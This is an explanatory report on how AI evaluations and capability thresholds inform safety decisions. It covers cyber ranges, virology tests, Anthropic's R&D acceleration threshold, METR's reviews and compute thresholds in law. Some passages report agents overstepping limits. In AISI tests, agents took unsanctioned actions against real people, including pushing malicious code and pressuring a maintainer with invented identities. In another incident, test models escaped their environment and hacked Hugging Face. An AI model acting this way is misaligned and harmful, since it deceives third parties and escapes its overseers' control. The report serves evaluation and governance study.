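A threshold can also be set too high. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warns that companies have begun to set thresholds that real virologists might not reach. For example, a company that worried only about VCT scores above 50% would treat the average expert virologist's score as harmless.

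### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

In capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, such as those in Cybench, a model has to find a hidden string of characters. Each puzzle tests one or two skills. An attack on a company involves many steps on many machines, so evaluators also build simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

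AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached the spending limit on each attempt, so these results may understate what it could do with a higher limit.

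In other ways, the range makes an attack look easier than it is. The model starts inside the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, but only if the first failure doesn't alert anyone. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once given access, and that its performance against good defences was unknown.

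The model failed a second range, which simulates the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure did not show that industrial systems were safe from it. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, the one Anthropic gave to its partners. That version completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

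By mid-2026, evaluators said that models had become too capable for many of these tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, called public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He said the company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits from this claim, but AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own ranges and planned to add active defenders. Newer benchmarks measure longer attacks, and Slater wants them to also record the cost and effort of an attack.

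Even on a new test, the highest achievable score can be well below 100%. ExploitGym gives models 898 real software flaws and asks them to use each one to run code of their choice. Its designers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. If the true share is 65%, a model with a raw score of 50% has solved 77% of the solvable tasks.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company limited access mainly because the model could turn flaws into working attack components and combine these into complete attacks, not because of a benchmark score.

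A cyberattack usually requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each ability separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. A defender who had planned around the trend would not have expected models to reach that level until about November.

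OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same. Epoch AI attributes the similar scores partly to saturated benchmarks and partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The two models' intervals overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its jump ahead of the trend. But Anthropic's own tests also found that Mythos could often develop the most serious kind of exploit, which earlier models rarely did.

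The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret because no unsaturated benchmark measures this ability. Instead, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain this rise, but so could more spending on the search. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much on searching in May as in a typical month of 2025, and found as many flaws per dollar as before, that alone could explain the whole increase.

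People who used Mythos gave conflicting reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including Mythos, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools.

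Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may have had few flaws left to find, because experts had already checked it unusually thoroughly. Either way, the result shows little about ordinary software, where most attacks would take place. The review concludes that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That can matter a great deal if human checking is the bottleneck. If a team can check 100 reports a week and the share describing real flaws rises from 20% to 80%, the team confirms 80 flaws a week instead of 20, even if the model detects none that its predecessor would have missed.

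People who disagreed about whether Mythos was "hype" were therefore partly discussing different abilities and different versions of the model. The evidence on exploitation was a good reason to restrict the model's release, but it doesn't show how many successful attacks a general release would have caused, because criminals also need access, targets and a way to profit.

### Agents that acted outside the test

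In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. To measure their full ability, it gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

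Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material an earlier agent had left online. A configuration error had also led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits, although others went outside the limits even when they had what they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

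No benchmark score had indicated this behaviour beforehand. The score on a simulated network depends on how far an agent gets through the planned attack, so an agent that spends days trying to deceive a stranger gets no credit and may appear to have failed. Capture-the-flag puzzles don't involve strangers whom an agent could deceive. The attempts failed, so they are better evidence of what agents will try than of what they can achieve. But they showed that an agent could pursue a deceptive plan against real people over a long period without being told to deceive anyone. AISI said such behaviour had been largely theoretical until recently.

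AISI also mentions recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, and sees the cases together as a change in the kind of risk. A capable agent could cause harm inside a developer's or evaluator's own systems before any attacker has access to the model, so keeping the model private would not rule out this danger. A low score on most hacking benchmarks would not rule it out either, because they measure how useful a model would be to a malicious user.

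### How quickly reality corrects a score

When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking, outsiders could check parts of the claim within weeks. AISI ran it on simulated networks, companies tried it on their own software, and curl's maintainer could judge whether each reported flaw was real. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI had enough evidence to confirm the jump in exploitation and question the jump in finding flaws. These checks were incomplete because only selected organisations had access and criminals don't publish their results.

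The corresponding check in biology took much longer. According to METR (2026), the Active Site trial required four people's full attention for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so time is a greater obstacle than money. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The notebook analysis that changed the interpretation of those results appeared in November 2026, when the models in the trial were more than a year old.

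Real attacks provide even less feedback. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, which is one reason experts still disagree about the danger. The absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety because such attacks were already very rare. If one serious attack would happen every 50 years on average and AI doubled that rate, the chance of seeing no attack in three years would fall only from 94% to 89%, so three years without an attack would barely help us tell whether AI had doubled the risk. Cyberattacks are common enough that a doubling could show up in a few months of data, although investigators would still have to work out whether AI was the cause.

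Contrary evidence is therefore likely to appear soon if a hacking score is too high. If the score is too low, the error may be revealed by a wave of attacks that defenders can study and respond to. A biology score that is too high or too low can go uncorrected for years, and an epidemic might be what finally exposes one that is too low. Developers therefore have much weaker evidence when they choose biological safeguards. Ho and Berg suggested repeating laboratory trials about every six months, and METR thinks that researchers can run them faster now that they have done it once. Even so, at the current pace of releases, developers would probably have replaced the tested models by the time each result came out.

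## How companies turn test results into safety decisions

Developers have to choose safeguards for a model long before anyone can check its biology score against real events. The leading companies make these choices under safety frameworks, which are published policies that set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

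### From a test to a safeguard

Barnett and Thiergart describe a procedure that these frameworks share. The developer lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, designs proxy tasks for each, and then tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards, holding back the release or stopping training. Some safeguards, such as filters that block answers about pathogens, limit what users can get from the model. Others protect the weights, because a thief who copies them can remove the filters.

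In the companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name two premises behind this procedure. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones appear.

A model can have a dangerous capability despite a low test score. On a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

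Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. A test that finds no dangerous ability is still evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If testers who would draw the ability out 80% of the time find nothing, the chance falls to 8%. If they would draw it out only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 26%. A reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried can't tell which case applies.

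Misuse is easier to test for than harm from a model that acts on its own. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. The developer can help them by removing the model's refusals or training it on the dangerous task, though attackers can do the same if the weights leak. A model acting on its own is harder to test because it might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out.

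The premise about warning signs depends on the size of the gap between the precursor and the danger. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured the gap in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. A method that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. The company planned to test again after every fourfold increase, and to set its warning tests so that they went off about sixfold before the danger. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, the sixfold buffer lasts

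log 6 / log 35 ≈ 0.50 years

or six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the buffer lasts three months. Faster AI research therefore gives developers less warning of every other danger, which is one reason to have a threshold for it.

### The biology decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. These included filters to block help with biological weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out that previous models crossed its threshold, but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. In the planning trial that Ho and Berg criticised, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the score of people with only the internet. Anthropic's mark for significant extra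 risk was a fivefold increase.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both decisions reversed the burden of proof, so that doubt about a danger became a reason to add extra safeguards rather than to release the model without them. This matters most when a test is saturated, because a perfect score neither proves a danger nor rules it out. A company that waits for proof then adds no extra safeguards, while a company that has to rule out the danger must add them or find other evidence.

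This reversal makes sense when the possible harm is large and the safeguards are cheap. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the danger is real, they are worth the money as long as the probability of real danger is above 0.2%. The biology tests of 2025 could hardly have lowered the probability that far. The later laboratory trial found no clear uplift from models of that period, but this doesn't make the decisions a mistake, because the companies didn't have the result yet and it didn't rule out a modest benefit.

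Once safeguards are in place, safety depends on whether they work. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. No test of the model's biological knowledge would have revealed this gap. After finding it, Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

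### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company at first defined by effective compute. The threshold applied if Anthropic observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Average growth in that period was 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35) in one year.

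That definition is precise but hard to apply. Measuring effective compute requires estimating how much computation an older method would have needed to match a new model, and nobody trains the older kind of model at that size to check the estimate.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from 2026, relies more on periodic risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from all its current models together. The threshold now depends on whether AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Anthropic judges this partly from the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits one line to its best models' scores before a chosen date, called the breakpoint, and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the index is rising twice as fast, but capabilities are improving twice as fast only if a point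 on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic reported a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. A simplified calculation shows why the range was so wide. The company's earlier trend, fitted to eight models, rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose the later line starts on the old trend T months before Mythos Preview and ends at its score. Then

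slope ratio = 1 + (5.8 / 13.6) × (12 / T) ≈ 1 + 5.1 / T

| Months between the breakpoint and Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 |

The same score can therefore put Anthropic well above the threshold or below it. One model is also too little evidence to tell whether progress jumped once or sped up permanently. If the pace of progress had permanently doubled, a model would have taken about five months to get 5.8 points above the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out shortly after Mythos Preview, was only one point above that trend, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic fits the lines only to models that advance its frontier and Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

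Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because its staff, who used the model every day, didn't find it close to replacing researchers. But they reported that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely if it means the model was as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour.

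Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments still need computers. If the pace of progress grows with the 0.3 power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a tenfold gain. The exponent is only an assumption, and if it were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

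METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports as its main result that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the upper half of that interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2.

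The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration considerably more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Outsiders who watched only product launches did not have the evidence from the internal models.

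Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. thezvi gives Anthropic's figure from the Opus 5.5 system card, the safety report for that model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's because it included newer models, but it also depended on how METR did the analysis:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
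|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

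Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a case of Goodhart's law affecting a safety threshold.

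METR also noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The AECI also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI has the same reservation about its own evidence that AI progress sped up around the release of reasoning models in 2024. But METR thought the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so the index could also understate the change.

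METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

That last guess matters if the threshold counts only AI's contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast.

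### Meeting a threshold on expectations

People who saw the same findings disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking only for herself, thought it had, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

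One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The slope shows a change of pace only after several models, and acting on expected progress partly solves this problem. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic bases its expectation partly on plans and internal results that it doesn't publish. It could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and no one outside the company would have been able to object.

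Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay costs much more than a filter on biology questions, so a company has more reason to ask for strong evidence before it accepts that it has crossed this threshold.

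### Criticism of the companies' reports

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their claims of safety. His main complaint was that the companies published high scores on tests of biology and hacking without explaining why those scores were compatible with low danger. He also thought the companies tested too weakly and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how weak the tests were.

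The METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk raised a similar objection to the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in a thread quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong. He noted that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Heavy users of the model had reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean gain of more than 3x. Wijk thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration.

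He also suspected that the staff's figures were inflated, and one reader replied that he didn't believe them, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. This is a good reason not to use the survey as evidence of either danger or safety, and by then the tests couldn't show safety either.

METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because it had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse. If none of 15 employees surveyed thought that a model could replace a researcher, the share of all employees who thought so could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence, even if the 15 were a random sample with well-informed opinions.

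METR also objected that the argument considered only full automation, when AI could speed up research dangerously before then. It still agreed with the report's conclusion. Its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field, convinced it that the risk was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed without that later evidence. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore correct, but its report did not give readers a good reason to accept it.

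Anthropic's second risk report, in August, again rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to rud.is, Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best tests had become saturated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models available on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

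In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he was initially sceptical of such reports but now values them because the August report contained alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. A company that publishes its weaknesses is easier to criticise than one that publishes only a conclusion. If commentators treat the two alike, they give other companies a reason to disclose less.

### When a company changes its threshold

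Anthropic has redefined its research threshold as its models have become more capable. There is a good case for revising thresholds, even though doing so this way looks like changing the standard to suit the results. Companies wrote the first thresholds before they had seen models anywhere near the danger, and some of the proxies turned out to be poor. Laboratory trials have shown that a model can outscore virologists on exams without giving novices a clear advantage, so a company that kept a threshold based on such exams would be ignoring the best evidence available.

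A company that only wants to avoid expensive safeguards could make the same argument. The direction and timing of revisions help to distinguish it from a company with a sincere reason. Learning more about a test should sometimes make a company stricter, so a series of revisions that all make a threshold harder to reach would be suspicious. A revision just after a model reaches the old threshold would be suspicious too. A company could reduce the suspicion by reporting its next few models under both the old and new definitions.

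### Bias or plain difficulty

The best evidence of biased reporting comes from the August risk report. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

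One would expect a figure like 1.97 from a company trying to stay just under a burdensome threshold of 2, but a single such figure could also easily occur by chance. Anthropic also counted a missing answer in the February survey as negative, an error that favored the company. The error involved only one answer, though, and carelessness is enough to explain it.

Anthropic also had a reason to exaggerate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors would pay more for a company whose AI speeds up its own research. But a company that files a prospectus can be liable for hiding a known risk, which is an honest reason to disclose the same fact. The November statement therefore doesn't show which incentive was stronger.

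Much of the uncertainty arises because the acceleration is hard to measure. METR took no payment and had far more access than usual, but its staff didn't all agree on the size of the acceleration, and their view of what might slow progress changed several times during the work. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People without Anthropic's incentives had made the same error, so even people measuring honestly would probably have recognized the acceleration late.

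Anthropic gave the public a firmer statement than it gave METR, though a less firm one would not have been difficult to publish. It already had both the estimate and the doubts about it in August, and it could have published the range without revealing how it trains its models.

### Stated assumptions and rules fixed in advance

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, such as a large enough gap between precursor capabilities and dangerous ones, so a strict version of the rule would immediately halt work on the most advanced models. The list would be useful even without the halt. If Anthropic had written in February that it was assuming there would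 be no danger before full automation, any reader could have raised METR's objection.

A company can also decide before a test which result would change its plans. For the AECI, it would have to fix the breakpoint, the models to include, the ratio that counts as a doubling and a rule for uncertain results. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold, but the interval reaches 2.8, so the result would still count as crossing the threshold if the company's rule required it to rule out a doubling.

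Anthropic had applied the stricter of these rules to biology in 2025. If it had relied on the slope and used the same rule for AI research, it would have had to treat the threshold as met in April 2026, when the range for Mythos Preview was 1.86 to 4.3. The company had other evidence for its decision, mainly its staff's experience with the model. But nobody outside the company could check it, and Anthropic had not said beforehand what kind of experience would have changed its decision.

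Fixed rules also have drawbacks. A published cutoff gives the developer a target to stay under, for instance by delaying the internal release of a strong model until after the measurement. And once a test is saturated, with models scoring near the maximum, a rule based on it is no longer useful. Developers therefore need to be able to change a rule, but they should do so before they know the next result.

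### Reviewers with deep access

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that it has published since October 2025. The reviewers saw evidence that the public could not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the February report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. In the autumn assessment, internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, changed METR's opinion about how fast Anthropic was progressing.

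Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the result, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was investigating. The argument is serious because a method that speeds up research would be valuable to every other developer. It is also convenient for the company, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions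 it covers.

The arrangement also depends on the company's goodwill, since Anthropic invited METR and could refuse particular requests. METR has acknowledged since its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that its methods would not work against a developer that set out to game them.

A second independent team with the same access could partly address the problem by reading the unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it reached the same conclusion, which would reveal nothing useful to competitors. thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report. Amodei has proposed laws that would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and let regulators block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice an acceleration as it happens. But if the company can still redact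 what they write, the public will learn their conclusions sooner without being any better able to check them.

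## Training compute and other proxies in law

Companies write their own capability thresholds and can change them, but a legal threshold binds every developer, including one that never tests for danger. Legislators therefore wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a developer's own tests. Most chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The amount above which a legal duty applies is called a compute threshold.

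### Why legislators chose compute

It would be more direct to tie rules to what a model can do. But as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, people often learn this only after training, or even after release. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. For a standard language model,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

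where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders can make a separate estimate from the hardware. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can sometimes lower a model's hacking score without losing anything, but unless it has better training methods, it can only lower training compute by building a weaker model. Hiding the computation is difficult because buying and powering thousands of chips leaves records. A rule based on compute also burdens few companies, since only a handful can afford the largest training runs.

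Training compute also used to track capability closely. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each major GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as its predecessor, and the gains were so regular that researchers called the pattern "scaling laws".

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to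 fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above this threshold. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

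The compute line determines which models these laws cover, but a separate definition determines which incidents a developer must report. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lowering the compute line would not have made the incident reportable, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

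### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

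A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world and still not count as a "frontier model" in California. This makes little difference for Anthropic, which publishes safety reports on its models anyway. It would matter more for a developer that built equally capable models, never used more than 10^26 operations to train one, and preferred not to publish reports. The totals under California law may be somewhat higher than Kaplan's, because they include the training of any earlier model that the developer modified.

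The main reason for the change is that developers need less computation for the same result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

operations in two years. That is less than a third of the EU's line. Falling from 10^26 to 10^25 takes only about 15 months.

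| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it is too high if developers have partly learned to raise scores without raising ability. But even a threefold yearly gain would let a developer reach the same capability with a ninth of the computation after two years. To keep covering the same capabilities, a legislature would have to lower its compute threshold every year.

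A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^25 FLOP to train models that are ordinary by then. Measuring effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, would solve both problems in principle, but Anthropic found it hard to do even for its own models.

### Drift and deliberate avoidance

As training becomes more efficient, models with the same capabilities fall below a compute threshold without anyone intending it. A developer might also train a smaller model, or count its operations differently, to stay under the threshold. Regularly lowering the threshold addresses the efficiency gains, but deliberate avoidance needs a different remedy because the developer will aim below the new threshold.

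The public evidence is consistent with drift. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less computation in pre-training than GPT-4.5, and Transformer gives commercial reasons for this. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10^27 operations and occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. Neither GPT-5's size nor Kaplan's disclosure is evidence that a developer shrank a model to avoid a legal duty, although compute totals alone would not reveal such a motive.

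Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, which is evidence that the company isn't trying to avoid such thresholds. The rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, so a small and very efficient developer would still be exempt.

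Developers currently have little to gain from staying under the American thresholds. At $2 an hour for each of the chips in the example above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, and few companies would weaken a product that expensive just to avoid publishing a report. They would have a much stronger incentive if crossing a threshold meant needing a licence, as in the model of scores gathering below a threshold. They could then look for ways to stay under it that weaken the model less, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers and not counting the larger one's computation.

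### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, would probably fail to reduce risk. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and extra computation while a model is answering can all make it more capable with little effect on its total training compute. Hooker also saw no good scientific basis for the specific thresholds in the laws, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

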